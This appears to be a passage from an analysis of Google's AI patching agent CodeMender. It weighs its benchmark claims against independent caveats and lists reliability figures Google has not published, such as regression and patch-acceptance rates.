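The Decoder raised questions about CodeMender at launch, and Google's later promise that developers approve every patch addresses only some of them. The reliability of the patches is still in question because Google Cloud describes CodeMender's checks but doesn't say how many bad patches pass them.

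Cyber Security 360 warned against reading Carbon's 71% on CWE-bench as the share of a company's software the model could secure. It also said someone would need to test the version customers receive, because Google ran its tests without the usual filters.

According to a Google paper reported on by IT Brief Australia, AI agents work best when there is a clear test of success, such as whether a C or C++ program still crashes. Its assessment is more cautious for errors in business logic and in authorisation, the part of a program that controls who may do what. For example, a flaw in an online shop might let customers see each other's orders without causing a crash, so the agent would have to know the shop's rules to recognise the problem.

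Several of Google's best results involve the kind of flaw that favours CodeMender. CyberGym consists of C and C++ programs, and V8 is written mostly in C++. A company mainly concerned about unauthorised access to customer records should give these results less weight and test CodeMender on past authorisation flaws in the company's own software.

Independent research gives further reason for caution. For example, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* reports a low rate of fully successful patches from OpenAI and Anthropic models on six difficult vulnerabilities.

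### The missing measurements

Google's CodeMender announcements and documentation leave out the figures most useful for deciding how far to trust its patches. For each missing figure, the table lists the closest one Google has given.

| Missing figure | Closest published figure |
|---|---|
| How often a patch causes a regression | None |
| Share of patches that developers accept unchanged | 72 merged open-source fixes, with no total for patches written or submitted |
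| Time from finding a flaw to releasing the fix | 1 to 2 days for Chrome, using Chrome's own process |
| Results for each programming language | Over 70% for 20 languages combined, for finding flaws only |
| Share of verified findings that are false alarms | None for CodeMender |
| How much the harness improves the fixes | None, although Google says it improves them |

The time reported for Chrome covers triage, repair, testing and release, but users aren't protected until they restart the browser, which can take much longer. Google Cloud says its default list of languages reflects where it has "the most benchmark coverage", which implies that Google has some results by language that it could publish.

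A company in the preview can collect several of these figures itself by recording every patch CodeMender proposes, whether the developer accepts, edits or rejects it, and whether anyone later has to reverse it. The figures take a while to become useful. If 5 of the first 100 accepted patches are found to cause regressions, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, or higher if other regressions have gone unnoticed.
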